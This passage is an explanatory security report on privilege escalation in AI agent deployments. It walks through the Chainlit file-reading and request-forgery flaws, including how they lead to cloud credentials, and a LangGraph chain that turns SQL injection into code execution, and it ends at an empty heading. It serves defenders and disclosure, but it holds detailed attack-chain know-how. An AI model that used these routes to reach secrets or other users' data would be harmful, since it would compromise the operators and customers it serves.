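# Privilege escalation through combined framework and infrastructure vulnerabilities in AI agent deployments

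## How an agent deployment is built and where its privileges lie

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. The agent framework is the software that connects the model to tools, memory and other agents, and runs the steps it chooses. The framework runs on infrastructure: hosts, containers, networks, package servers, cloud accounts and identity management systems. Each of these parts has its own rules about who may do what.

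Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those granted. In an agent deployment, an attacker can sometimes do this in stages. For instance, a flaw in the framework exposes a key, which the attacker then uses to access a cloud account whose owner gave it overly broad permissions. Researchers and companies disclosed a number of such cases in 2025 and 2026, in frameworks such as Chainlit, LangGraph and Langflow, in the personal agent OpenClaw, and in the agent services of the large cloud providers.

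Agents can also act on far more than they could two years ago. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A growing share of those tools take actions rather than only retrieve information.

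### One request, from the chat window to the database

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer, Dana, logs in, writes that a lamp arrived broken, and asks for a refund.

The chat window is part of the user interface, which checks Dana's password and opens a session. The password check is authentication, which establishes that the user is Dana. Authorization, which MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines separately, determines what she may reach. (MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a public list of types of software weakness.) At this step Dana's own permissions apply, so she can see only her own orders and messages. When a system serves many customers, or tenants, the interface must keep them apart, as Zaban and Shani point out in *ChainLeak* (2026), a study of the framework Chainlit for the security company Zafran.

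Dana's message then goes to the framework, which runs on one of the shop's servers. The framework assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The shop has set up three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund, and one fetches a photo from a web address so that the model can inspect the damage. The framework runs under an account that the shop's engineers created for the server. Dana's login is now data that the framework may or may not pass along.

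The model receives the prompt and returns text. It has no account at the shop and no connection to the database, so it has no permissions there. To answer Dana's message with a refund, it returns a structured proposal containing the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps: the application sends the prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs code on its own side, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. One of OpenAI's example tools issues a refund for a lost order.

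The framework's dispatcher carries out the proposal by looking up the tool by name and running it with the arguments the model supplied. It usually checks first that the arguments have the right shape (the amount is a number, the order number is text), but this check doesn't determine whether Dana may have this much money back for this order. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses "capability gating" for deciding which tools an agent has, and "per-call authorization" for deciding whether a particular call, with its particular values, may go ahead. The paper examines the public code of three sets of building blocks for agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three had capability gating by default, but none had a default per-call check that would reliably block an unauthorized value. Developers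 can add one, and the shop's engineers may have done so, but the framework does not require it.

The refund function runs inside the server process. Zaban and Shani place tool execution in "the backend server's security context", which in practice means the operating system applies the rights of the server's account. Those rights cover every file the account can read, every machine it can reach over the network, and every password and key the engineers have stored there. Some tools run elsewhere. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and one kind of code execution on its own machines, while shell commands and file edits run wherever the customer's application runs. But according to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that customers wrote themselves, such as the shop's refund tool.

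The process also needs an identity in the cloud, because the shop rents its database and photo storage from a cloud provider. This identity, called the execution role, has the permissions that a running agent or tool uses. The provider checks whether the role may open the database, but it checks nothing about Dana. The shop's engineers gave the whole server a single role, so that role carries the permissions for all three tools even while the agent is only looking up an order.

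Finally, the server sends the query to the database using its own database account, which can read every customer's orders because the agent has to serve every customer. If the query returns only Dana's lamp order, that is because whoever wrote the tool made it add Dana's customer number to the query.

Surapani and colleagues sort the holders of authority in such a system into five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints, such as databases and mailboxes. They say that in a well-formed system, authority begins with the human and can only narrow as it passes down. In the shop it widens, because Dana is allowed to see only her own four orders, but a few steps later a process acting on her message can read everybody's. Tool endpoints also supply text to the model, so a stranger's instructions in an e-mail or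 an order note can reach it along with everything else it reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### Libraries and complete agent programs

The shop's developers built its agent by importing a framework as a library and writing the application around it. They chose the account and role under which the agent runs. If that account and role have few permissions, a flaw in the framework gives an attacker little access.

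OpenClaw and Nanobot, by contrast, are finished programs that a person installs on a computer, with the planning loop and the connections to the machine already in place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a source-code audit of such agents, stress that these programs run with the full privileges of whoever starts them. Those can include access to the command shell, files, browser, messaging accounts and stored passwords. The components that build prompts, load add-ons (called skills) and check permissions all have the same privileges as the whole agent, so no internal boundary would contain a fault in any one of them.

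By default, a local agent can reach everything its owner can. For the shop's agent, someone had to decide what the server could reach, and a cloud administrator can look that decision up. These defaults can be changed, since a developer can run a library under an administrator's account, and a careful owner can give OpenClaw a separate machine with nothing valuable on it.

### Temporary credentials and sandboxes

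A process has to prove to the cloud provider that it holds its execution role. Cloud providers therefore offer a metadata service, which runs locally and gives a cloud machine information about itself, including temporary credentials for its role. Engineers could instead store a permanent key on the server, but anyone who copied it could use it until somebody cancelled it. According to *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the service spares customers from distributing sensitive credentials to machines by hand, and the credentials it supplies change frequently.

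The original version of Amazon's service is weak because it answers a plain request from any program on the machine. An attacker who can make one of those programs send a request may therefore receive the role's credentials. The second version requires the caller to obtain a session token first. AWS introduced it as a further layer of defense inside the machine, to limit the damage from a vulnerable or misconfigured application.

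A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep code from reaching the host, the network or other users. Containers and virtual machines are common ways to build one. Agents need sandboxes most when they write and run code, because nobody has reviewed that code before it runs. MITRE advises developers to run generative AI components in an untrusted or non-privileged space because their output cannot be relied on. However, a sandbox confines only what runs inside it. Zhang and colleagues describe a dispatcher that looks for a tool at a location outside the sandbox, where even a working sandbox gives no protection. Sandboxed code that can still reach the metadata service may also be able to collect the role's credentials without touching the host.

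### Escalation, chains and confused deputies

Testers distinguish between vertical and horizontal privilege escalation. Y-Security's *Testing for Privilege Escalation* (2024) uses "vertical" for gaining access to what more privileged accounts can reach, such as an administrator's functions, and "horizontal" for gaining access to what belongs to a similar account, such as another customer's details at an online bank. In the shop, Dana would escalate vertically if she could change the refund rules, and horizontally if she could read a neighbour's order. Horizontal escalation repeated across a million customers can expose as much personal data as an administrator's password would. How much an attacker gains also depends on where they start, so a stranger who takes full control without logging in has gained more than a logged-in user who picks up one extra right.

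A vulnerability chain is a sequence of two or more weaknesses in which one makes the next possible. MITRE calls the earlier weakness "primary" and the later one "resultant". In its standard example, an arithmetic error causes a program to reserve too little memory, and data written there later overflow the reserved space. MITRE's *Chains and Composites* contrasts a chain with a composite, in which several weaknesses must be present at the same time, so removing any one of them can prevent the attack.

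MITRE's examples mostly concern mistakes in program code. The chains in agent deployments span several systems, and the later link need not be a bug. It can be a role with broad permissions that works as configured. A software update can fix the first link but leave those permissions unchanged, so an attacker who finds another way to use the role can still exploit them.

Many of these chains involve a confused deputy, a program induced to use its rights for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its use, so the company had given it permission to write to its own directory, which also held the company's billing records.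 When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the notes was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra right. The shop could introduce the same flaw by adding permissions to the server's role, without changing its refund tool. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to provide the right to write along with the destination.

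*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the problem in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

The agent has a right to access the target that the user lacks. For example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has logged in properly, the request is genuine, and the agent's account is allowed to query the personnel database, so a check on the agent's rights alone would let the query through.

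MITRE's *CWE-441*, which covers this class of weakness, lists three conditions: the intermediary has different access from the requester, the attacker cannot send the request to the target directly, and the attacker can craft a request that the intermediary was never meant to forward. MITRE recommends passing the original requester's identity through to the target. In the shop, the database would then receive Dana's identity with the query and apply her rights to it.

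MITRE adds that most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker could be described as confused deputy problems, since the vulnerable program already had the right to open files or run code. The term is therefore easy to overuse. It is most helpful where two parties have clearly different rights and the system no longer distinguishes between their requests.

### The flaws that recur

Most of the individual flaws in these cases are types that web developers have dealt with for many years. MITRE categorizes them as *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*. Zhang and colleagues also describe the faults they look for as ordinary, and say the difference is the authority behind them.

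Remote code execution is the ability to run one's own code on someone else's machine over a network. Several kinds of mistakes can allow it, such as treating a user's text as part of a program. The attacker's code starts with the rights of the process that runs it. On the shop's server, it can read whatever the agent's process can read and use the same cloud permissions.

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send network requests of the attacker's choosing. The shop's photo tool is an obvious candidate because it fetches whatever web address a customer supplies. The request comes from inside the shop's network, so it may reach internal pages or the metadata service, which the customer could not reach from outside. MITRE's *CWE-918* classifies this flaw as a type of confused deputy and lists it as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning products. It also records that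 in April 2026 attackers used such a flaw in a language-model toolkit to find open network services. Where the legitimate destinations are known, MITRE recommends listing them and refusing requests to any others.

When a program doesn't check who owns an object, a user can reach another user's object by giving its identifier. For example, Dana changes the order number in a request and receives a neighbour's order, because the program checks that the order exists but not that it belongs to her. Security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, and PentesterLab's *Horizontal Privilege Escalation* identifies it as the usual mechanism behind horizontal escalation. The fix is to check ownership everywhere the program accepts an identifier.

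Programs use SQL to query many databases. An SQL injection flaw arises when a program inserts a user's input into a query without neutralizing characters that have a special meaning in SQL. The database then processes part of the input as a command. The attacker's next actions depend on the database account's permissions, and the agent's account can read all orders. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the input to the database separately.

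A program can save an object, such as the state of a conversation, as a string of bytes and rebuild it later, which is called deserialization. This is unsafe with some storage formats because the bytes can include instructions that run during the rebuilding, so anyone who can alter the saved data may be able to run code when the program loads it. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that loads a skill from a public marketplace in such a format. Safer formats hold only plain data.

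The last flaw is a timing problem that MITRE lists as a time-of-check time-of-use race. A program checks that a file is in a permitted folder, then opens it a moment later. If an attacker replaces the file in between, or makes its name point to a different file, the program opens something it never checked. A sound fix is to run the check on the opened file and then use that same opened file, so that changing the name has no effect.

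### The same flaw on two servers

Public accounts of such flaws often use four labels. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability in one product, and a CWE number identifies a type of weakness. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, with scores of 9 or more counted as critical. A high score means that a flaw could do serious harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in its KEV catalog. A flaw missing from the catalog may still have been exploited, since attacks can go unnoticed.

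A CVE's score usually rates the flaw in general, without the details of any one company's installation, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the shop has a second server that displays its public catalogue, and both servers have the same modest flaw, which lets an outsider read files but not change anything or run code. On the catalogue server, the outsider gets product descriptions, perhaps some source code, and little else of value.

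The agent's server has to connect to everything the agent uses. Its settings contain the model provider's key, the database password, the payment service's key and the secret with which the shop signs login sessions. Zaban and Shani describe how a file-reading flaw exposes such secrets. With the signing secret and a customer's identifier, an attacker can forge a session and take over that customer's account, which is sideways escalation. If an administrator's account uses the same kind of session, the attacker can take it over in the same way, which is upward escalation. If the engineers stored cloud credentials in the settings, the attacker can also reach storage, internal data and other services in the cloud account, as far as those credentials' permissions allow.

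The attacker has still only read files. Both servers would have the same CVE and published score, so a security team that prioritized repairs by score alone would have no reason to fix the agent first.

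## Chainlit: from a file-reading flaw to the cloud account

Chainlit, the framework that Zaban and Shani studied, had a file-reading flaw of this kind until December 2025. It also had a server-side request forgery flaw. Neither flaw let an attacker run code on the server, but in some installations they let a logged-in user use the server's secrets and permissions to reach other users' accounts, internal services and the company's cloud account.

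Developers use Chainlit to build chat applications. It provides the chat window, the login and part of the server software, and it connects to model services and to other frameworks, such as LangChain. Zaban and Shani put its downloads at about 700,000 a month and more than 5 million over the previous year. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported over 220,000 in one week and 7.3 million in total. These figures don't conflict, because they cover different periods, but they don't show how many installations exist, because one company's build system may download the same package many times. Zaban and Shani also searched the open internet for Chainlit servers and found several, some at large companies and academic institutions.

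### What each flaw gave an attacker

In Chainlit, an "element" is anything attached to a message, such as an image or a PDF. Developers can create custom elements, such as a form, and the user's browser sends updates to the server when the user fills one in. The server checked that an update was for a custom element, but it didn't check the other details, including where the element's contents came from. A user could therefore make the server copy one of its own files into the user's session. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22218* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an attacker needed a login and could obtain any file the Chainlit service could read.

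The most valuable data was usually the keys and passwords in the environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. The file-reading flaw could also expose other users' conversations, depending on the application's setup. LangChain can keep a cache on disk with every user's prompts and the model's answers, so an attacker who read that file at intervals could follow everyone's conversations. Some installations used SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, so an attacker could copy all the users and messages at once. In the shop, Dana could have read her neighbours' complaints with this flaw alone.

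The request-forgery flaw was in the same feature, which also let an element's contents come from a web address. Chainlit saves conversations through a component called a data layer. The official one uses the PostgreSQL database, but developers can choose alternatives based on Amazon's DynamoDB or on SQLAlchemy, a Python library that works with many databases. Only the SQLAlchemy data layer had this flaw, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-22219* (2026) also states. That data layer fetched whatever address the user supplied and saved the response in the company's configured storage, where the attacker could retrieve it. Many request-forgery flaws never show the attacker the response, which makes them much less useful for stealing data.

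A company that used the official data layer therefore had the file-reading flaw but not the request-forgery flaw.

### From the server's secrets to other systems

An attacker needed Chainlit's signing secret and other users' identifiers to take over their accounts, as in the example of the shop. If the developers had enabled logins, the secret could be among the environment variables. Zaban and Shani say an attacker could get the identifiers from a copied database or by guessing the company's e-mail addresses.

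Request forgery is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which addresses to try. In Chainlit, an attacker could first use the file-reading flaw to read the environment variables, which often contain the names and addresses of internal services, and then query those services through the request-forgery flaw.

An attacker could reach the cloud account by two routes, each requiring only one of the Chainlit flaws. If a company kept cloud credentials in environment variables, for example so that Chainlit could save attachments to cloud storage, an attacker could read them through the file-reading flaw. If Chainlit ran on an Amazon virtual machine that accepted version 1 of the metadata service, an attacker could use the request-forgery flaw to obtain the temporary credentials of the machine's execution role. The damage depended on the credentials' permissions. If they only allowed writing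 attachments to one storage folder, an attacker would get little further than that folder.

### Why version 2 of the metadata service blocked one route

Version 1 of Amazon's metadata service answers any program on the machine, including a vulnerable Chainlit server. The program only has to send a GET request, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page.

Amazon introduced version 2 in 2019. A program must first send a PUT request, which is normally used to deliver data, to get a secret token. It must then include the token in a header, a labelled line sent with a request, each time it asks for information. AWS accepts the token for up to six hours, and only from the machine that requested it.

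The attacker in the Chainlit case could control only the address of the request. The server always sent a GET request, so the attacker couldn't obtain a token, and couldn't have added one to a header anyway. Zaban and Shani give this as the reason the attack didn't work against version 2. Chainlit's code was just as faulty on a machine that required version 2, but that setting, which a cloud administrator controls, kept the attacker from retrieving the role's credentials this way.

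InfoQ (2023) lists four problems that version 2 addresses: misconfigured web application firewalls, misconfigured reverse proxies (servers that pass outside requests to internal ones), unpatched request-forgery flaws, and misconfigured network firewalls and address translation. A misconfigured web application firewall played a part in the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, according to PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services*. Duo, a security company, quotes Colm MacCárthaigh of AWS as saying that version 2 starts with a PUT request because the vast majority of the misconfigured firewalls Amazon examined would not pass one on.

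The protection works only if the machine rejects version 1 requests. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes one setting that makes the token optional and another that makes it required. If the token is optional, an attacker can simply send a version 1 request. Amazon has gradually changed its defaults. In 2023 it announced that new types of virtual machine would support only version 2, though InfoQ notes that customers could still enable version 1 during the transition. Machines started from the standard image of Amazon Linux 2023 also require version 2, but AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that customers can override this.

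The protection from version 2 also depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do. An attacker who could run code on the machine, or choose a request's method and headers as well as its address, could obtain a token and use it.

Attackers look for machines that still accept version 1. BeyondMachines reports that from March 13 to 25, 2025, attackers, probably a single group, used request-forgery flaws in websites hosted on Amazon's machines to seek role credentials. Similar flaws are common in agent tools. The Hacker News reports that BlueRock, a security company, found one in MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool that converts documents to a simple text format. The flaw exposed role credentials on Amazon machines with version 1. BlueRock also analyzed more than 7,000 tool servers for the Model Context Protocol and judged that over 36.7% were likely to have a similar weakness.

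### What version 2 left exposed

Requiring version 2 would have blocked only one of the ways an attacker could use the Chainlit flaws:

| What the attacker could obtain | Flaw used | Conditions | Blocked by requiring version 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and passwords in environment variables | File reading | The company keeps them there | No |
| Other users' accounts | File reading | Logins enabled, signing secret readable, user identifiers known | No |
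| All prompts and answers | File reading | LangChain with a cache on disk | No |
| The whole Chainlit database | File reading | SQLAlchemy data layer with SQLite | No |
| Data from internal services | Request forgery, often with addresses found by file reading | SQLAlchemy data layer, and a service that answers such requests | No |
| Temporary credentials of the execution role | Request forgery | SQLAlchemy data layer, on an Amazon machine that accepts version 1 | Yes |

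A company that requires version 2 of the metadata service can still expose its cloud account through a storage key kept in an environment variable. The key never passes through the metadata service, so the token requirement does not protect it. If the key is permanent, it is also more useful to an attacker than the role's temporary credentials because it does not expire.

Installing the corrected version of Chainlit doesn't invalidate secrets that were already stolen. An attacker who copied the signing secret could keep forging sessions until the company replaced it. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire makes this point in *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026). He advises companies to replace their keys, cancel tokens and review the application's cloud roles as well as updating the software. He also recommends reducing those roles to least privilege and limiting which systems the application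 can contact.

Security teams will find that advice hard to follow for installations they don't know about. Zaban told Williams that employees often set up Chainlit to test an idea or demonstrate it, and that these copies are "rarely patched and often hold production API keys". A forgotten demonstration with a production key could give an attacker the same access as the company's main chatbot.

### Disclosure and repair

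Zafran reported the flaws to Chainlit on November 23, 2025. The maintainers acknowledged the report on December 9 and released version 2.9.4, which fixed both flaws, on December 24. VulnCheck assigned two CVE identifiers on January 6, 2026 and published them on January 19. Zaban and Shani published their account the next day.

The fix made Chainlit check updates to custom elements more strictly. Chainlit's release notes, reproduced on the site NewReleases, mentioned a security fix without describing the danger. They also warned that anyone who stored conversations had to change a database table when installing the update. Companies using the SQLAlchemy data layer, which were exposed to both flaws, therefore had to make this change before they were safe.

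In an earlier release, version 1.3.1 in October 2024, Chainlit's developers withdrew some recent protections on file access because these had stopped elements from displaying properly. In the release notes, they warned of a known vulnerability that could allow unauthorized access to files and advised against using elements in production until the next release.

### Why the severity scores differ

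VulnCheck scored the file-reading flaw at 7.1 and the request-forgery flaw at 8.3 under CVSS version 4.0, and MITRE's official records list these scores. Under the older version 3, the flaws score 6.5 and 7.7, according to *CVE-2026-22218* (2026) and *CVE-2026-22219* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The file-reading flaw is therefore rated "high" under version 4.0 but "medium" under version 3.

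Zaban and Shani call both flaws critical, but neither reaches 9, the minimum for a critical rating, in the official records. BeyondMachines scores the file-reading flaw 6.5, which is the official CVSS version 3 score, and the request-forgery flaw 9.1, which matches neither official score.

VulnCheck's 7.1 score for the file-reading flaw leaves out whatever an attacker could do with a stolen cloud key, which for many companies would be the worst of the damage. The score counts a serious loss of confidential data on the Chainlit server but no effect on other systems. For the request-forgery flaw, VulnCheck counted a serious loss of confidential data on both.

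### What Zafran confirmed, and whether anyone attacked

Zaban and Shani confirmed the flaws in live applications at unnamed major companies. They also built a working demonstration in which one user obtained other users' prompts and answers from the LangChain cache. They describe how an attacker could reach other accounts and the cloud, but they don't report taking over any company's cloud account. The claim in their title that the flaws "enable cloud takeover" is plausible for a server with broad cloud permissions but goes further than the tests they describe.

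There was no known exploitation when the flaws became public. In its assessments for the CVE records, CISA marked exploitation of the request-forgery flaw as "none" on January 20. The next day it marked the file-reading flaw as "poc", which means that a public demonstration existed but CISA had no evidence of attacks. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, also found no confirmed exploitation at the time of disclosure. These assessments cover only the first days, and later misuse of stolen keys would be hard to notice. Feick told Williams that actions with stolen credentials can look legitimate because they use the application's own identity.

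Attackers have since exploited the same type of flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models. In August 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that they were using a critical request-forgery flaw in the tool to steal credentials and other secrets.

Another request-forgery flaw in Chainlit became public on August 25, 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-45019* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives it a score of 7.2. Attackers could exploit it without logging in on installations with an optional feature for connecting tools. The server did not return the responses, but attackers could still find internal services and send them requests that changed data. The flaw was present from the 2.4.0 pre-release until version 2.12.0, so companies that used the feature and had installed 2.9.4 to fix the January flaws had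 to update again.

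## LangGraph: two flaws in an agent's stored memory

The Chainlit flaws let attackers read files and send requests from the server, but not run their own code on it. Two flaws in LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents that work through many steps, let attackers run code when combined, which could give them control of the server. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), written for the security company Check Point, described the chain in June. The first flaw was an SQL injection with a severity score of 7.3, and the second was an unsafe deserialization with a score of 6.8, so neither is critical by itself.

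### How LangGraph saves an agent's work

Developers build a LangGraph agent as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as calling the model or running a tool. After each step, a component called the checkpointer saves a snapshot of the agent's state, called a checkpoint. The state is whatever the agent carries forward, usually the conversation so far and the results of its tools. In LangChain's example, an agent with two nodes in a row produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node.

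Suppose the shop built its refund agent with LangGraph, and a manager must approve large refunds. Dana asks for one on Friday evening. The checkpointer saves the agent's state as a checkpoint, so the program can stop while it waits. When the manager approves the refund on Monday, LangGraph loads the checkpoint and continues from there. Checkpoints also let an agent remember earlier messages and restart after a crash from the last successful step.

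Each checkpoint belongs to a thread, which in a chat application is usually one conversation. An application can retrieve a thread's past checkpoints by calling `get_state_history`, and can narrow the results with a filter. If the developer leaves out the thread's identifier, the function returns checkpoints from every thread. LangChain suggests doing this for an administrator's view. The database stores all users' conversations together, so the application has to separate them.

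Developers choose the database. LangChain recommends SQLite for experiments and local work, and PostgreSQL, MongoDB or Redis for production.

### Why the deserialization flaw looked minor

LangGraph saves most of the state in msgpack, a compact binary format that its developers extended to store Python objects such as dates. When LangGraph loaded a checkpoint, it rebuilt each object from the saved data without restricting which types the data could name. Specially crafted data could therefore make the server run an attacker's code during loading.

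This does no harm while only LangGraph writes to the database, because the loader receives only what LangGraph saved. The maintainers made this argument in a GitHub advisory, *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (March 5, 2026). They called the flaw a "post-exploitation" issue because an attacker would first need to alter the stored checkpoints, and in most deployments anyone able to do that would already have caused a serious incident. The score of 6.8 is likewise based on an attacker with high privileges. The maintainers also said they knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments.

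They listed several ways an attacker might gain the necessary access, such as a compromised database or leaked credentials. All of these involve changing what the database stores. But the loader processes query results, and the SQL injection let an attacker change those results without changing the stored data.

### How the injection supplied false data

A filter pairs a field name with a value, for example "user" with "Dana". The SQLite checkpointer sent the values to the database separately from the query, which is the standard protection against SQL injection. But it inserted the field names directly into the query text, as the maintainers explain in GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025). A user who could choose the field name could rewrite part of the query.

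The simplest use of this flaw was to cancel the filter and read other users' checkpoints. Porat found a more serious use, in which an attacker could make the query return an extra record that the attacker had written and that had never been in the database. LangGraph deserialized this record like any other checkpoint, and the second flaw then let its contents run as code with the rights of the server process.

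The attacker needed no permission to write to the database, and according to Check Point a single request was enough. Each flaw is scored separately, so neither score reflects that an attacker with low privileges could combine them to cause serious damage of every kind. The injection's score requires only low privileges but counts mainly the loss of confidential data, while the deserialization flaw's score counts the wider damage but requires high privileges.

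In their advisory on the injection, the maintainers doubted that it was always a privilege escalation, since users who can choose field names would typically be entitled to query the database anyway. That is reasonable for an administrator's tool but less convincing for a customer's search page, because the shop could let Dana search her own history by any field without meaning to show her anyone else's. The maintainers warned that the flaw bypassed access controls based on these fields. They did not mention code execution, although Porat had reported both flaws to LangChain three weeks earlier, on November 19, 2025. A security team that read the advisory in December would have learned of the risk to data, but not that an attacker might take over the server.

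### Which installations were exposed

An installation with the old versions was exposed to the chain if it met all of these conditions:

- The company hosted LangGraph itself.
- It used the SQLite checkpointer. (Check Point also includes Redis, discussed below.)
- The application let users reach the history function and control its filter. With SQLite, they had to control the field names, because control of the values was not enough.

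Check Point notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so anyone could send it requests unless the operator had added a login or a network restriction.

Porat puts LangGraph's monthly downloads at more than 50 million, and Check Point puts them at about 46.5 million. Nobody has published the number of exposed installations, but it must be far smaller, since SQLite is meant for experiments and many applications never let users search the history. Experimental installations can still matter, as with the forgotten Chainlit demonstrations that held production keys.

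LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, used PostgreSQL and so did not run the faulty SQLite code. Customers couldn't add that code themselves because the service did not accept custom checkpointers, as LangChain's *How do I configure checkpointing in LangGraph?* confirmed in October 2025. PostgreSQL is still the default, but LangChain now also offers MongoDB, and an early-stage feature lets customers supply their own checkpointer. Customers who do so need to check it for similar flaws.

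Porat also found less serious weaknesses in the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers, where the code inserted numbers, such as the result limit, directly into queries. Python doesn't enforce declared types at runtime, so text could arrive where the code expected a number. LangChain fixed these too, though the maintainers did not consider the result limit issue a vulnerability, since exploiting it would require an application to accept unchecked input.

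### The parallel flaw in Redis

The Redis checkpointer had a similar injection flaw, CVE-2026-27022, with a score of 6.5. Redis uses its own search language instead of SQL, and the checkpointer inserted field names and values into searches without escaping special characters. According to GitHub's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026), an attacker who controlled the filter could retrieve checkpoints from every thread. In an application with many tenants, this is horizontal escalation, because one customer could read every other customer's conversations.

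The maintainers do not claim that the Redis flaw leads to code execution, and its score reflects only the loss of confidential data. Check Point lists Redis among the databases on which the full chain works, but Porat describes the steps only for SQLite. The official advisories also place the Redis flaw in a JavaScript package of LangGraph and the deserialization flaw in a Python one. The well-documented danger of the Redis flaw is therefore that users could read each other's data.

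The sources also disagree about which version fixed the flaw. The Hacker News lists Redis package versions before 1.0.1 as vulnerable, which would make 1.0.1 safe. The official advisory and NVD's *CVE-2026-27022 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, both list 1.0.2 as the first fixed version. Companies running 1.0.1 should therefore update to 1.0.2 or later. They should also check which package they have, because LangChain's *Checkpointer integrations* lists a Python package for Redis from a separate project with almost the same name.

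| Flaw | Component | Score | What an attacker gained | First corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644, SQL injection | SQLite checkpointer (Python) | 7.3 | Other users' checkpoints, and control over the records a query returned | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1, December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27022, query injection | Redis checkpointer (JavaScript) | 6.5 | Other users' checkpoints | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2, February 2026 |
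| CVE-2026-28277, unsafe deserialization | Checkpoint loading (Python) | 6.8 | Code execution, if the attacker could supply a checkpoint | langgraph 1.0.10, March 2026 |

### An update that leaves the loader open by default

Porat writes that the fix to the SQLite checkpointer effectively breaks the chain, because an attacker can no longer add a false record to the results. The fix for the deserialization flaw is less complete. LangGraph now has a strict mode in which the loader rebuilds only a built-in set of safe types and any others the application needs. LangGraph can work out most of these additional types from the data types the developer has already declared.

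Developers have to switch strict mode on. Otherwise the loader accepts any type and only logs a warning about those it doesn't recognize. LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026) shows that the default was still permissive in November 2026 and advises new applications to restrict it. The default probably remains permissive because a strict one could stop existing agents from loading their own saved work. A company can therefore install every update and still have a server that would run code from a falsified checkpoint, though an attacker would need a new way to deliver one.

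Some checkpointers don't support strict mode's list of permitted types, and with these LangGraph may skip the check and log a warning. A developer's custom loading code can also bypass the check. The maintainers recommend restricting who can write to the checkpoint database, whether or not strict mode is on.

The same loader has had other flaws of this type. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package* lists one from 2025 that allowed remote code execution through JSON checkpoints. Porat wrote on June 11, 2026 that loading JSON did not lead to code execution. Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) described another JSON flaw that could lead to code execution if an attacker could alter stored checkpoints. OSV lists the fix in version 4.1.1. Because of this history, strict mode is worth having even where no injection flaw is known.

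### What a compromised server exposes

According to Check Point, an attacker could steal a LangGraph server's keys for model providers, its full conversation history, and customer records from connected systems, and could use the server to reach the internal network. The attacker could also change how the agent behaves towards every later user, whereas a prompt injection may affect only one session.

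The operator can't remove all of this. The server must be able to read checkpoints to resume work, so anyone who controls the server can read them too, although the operator can delete old ones. The agent also needs some way to call a model.

The rest depends largely on how the company set up the server. If the shop's database account can read every order, so can the attacker, but engineers could limit that account to the fields the agent needs. Firewall rules determine which internal systems the server can contact. The maintainers also mention cloud credentials available to the running program. The execution role's permissions determine what an attacker could do with them. Unlike in the Chainlit case, requiring version 2 of Amazon's metadata service would not help much, because the attacker can already run code on the machine.

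Check Point, which sells security products for agents, advises companies to put authentication in front of a LangGraph server and keep the server off untrusted networks. These measures would stop strangers but not a logged-in customer whose search page passes a filter to the history function, so companies still need the software update. For Redis, the maintainers suggest that applications also accept field names only from a fixed list.

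Check Point also recommends least privilege for every credential the agent holds and, where possible, a credential broker in place of long-lived keys. A broker is a separate service that stores the permanent key and issues temporary credentials when the agent needs them. An attacker who still controls the server can request new credentials from the broker as the agent does, so narrow permissions matter as much as short lifetimes.

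### Discovery and exploitation

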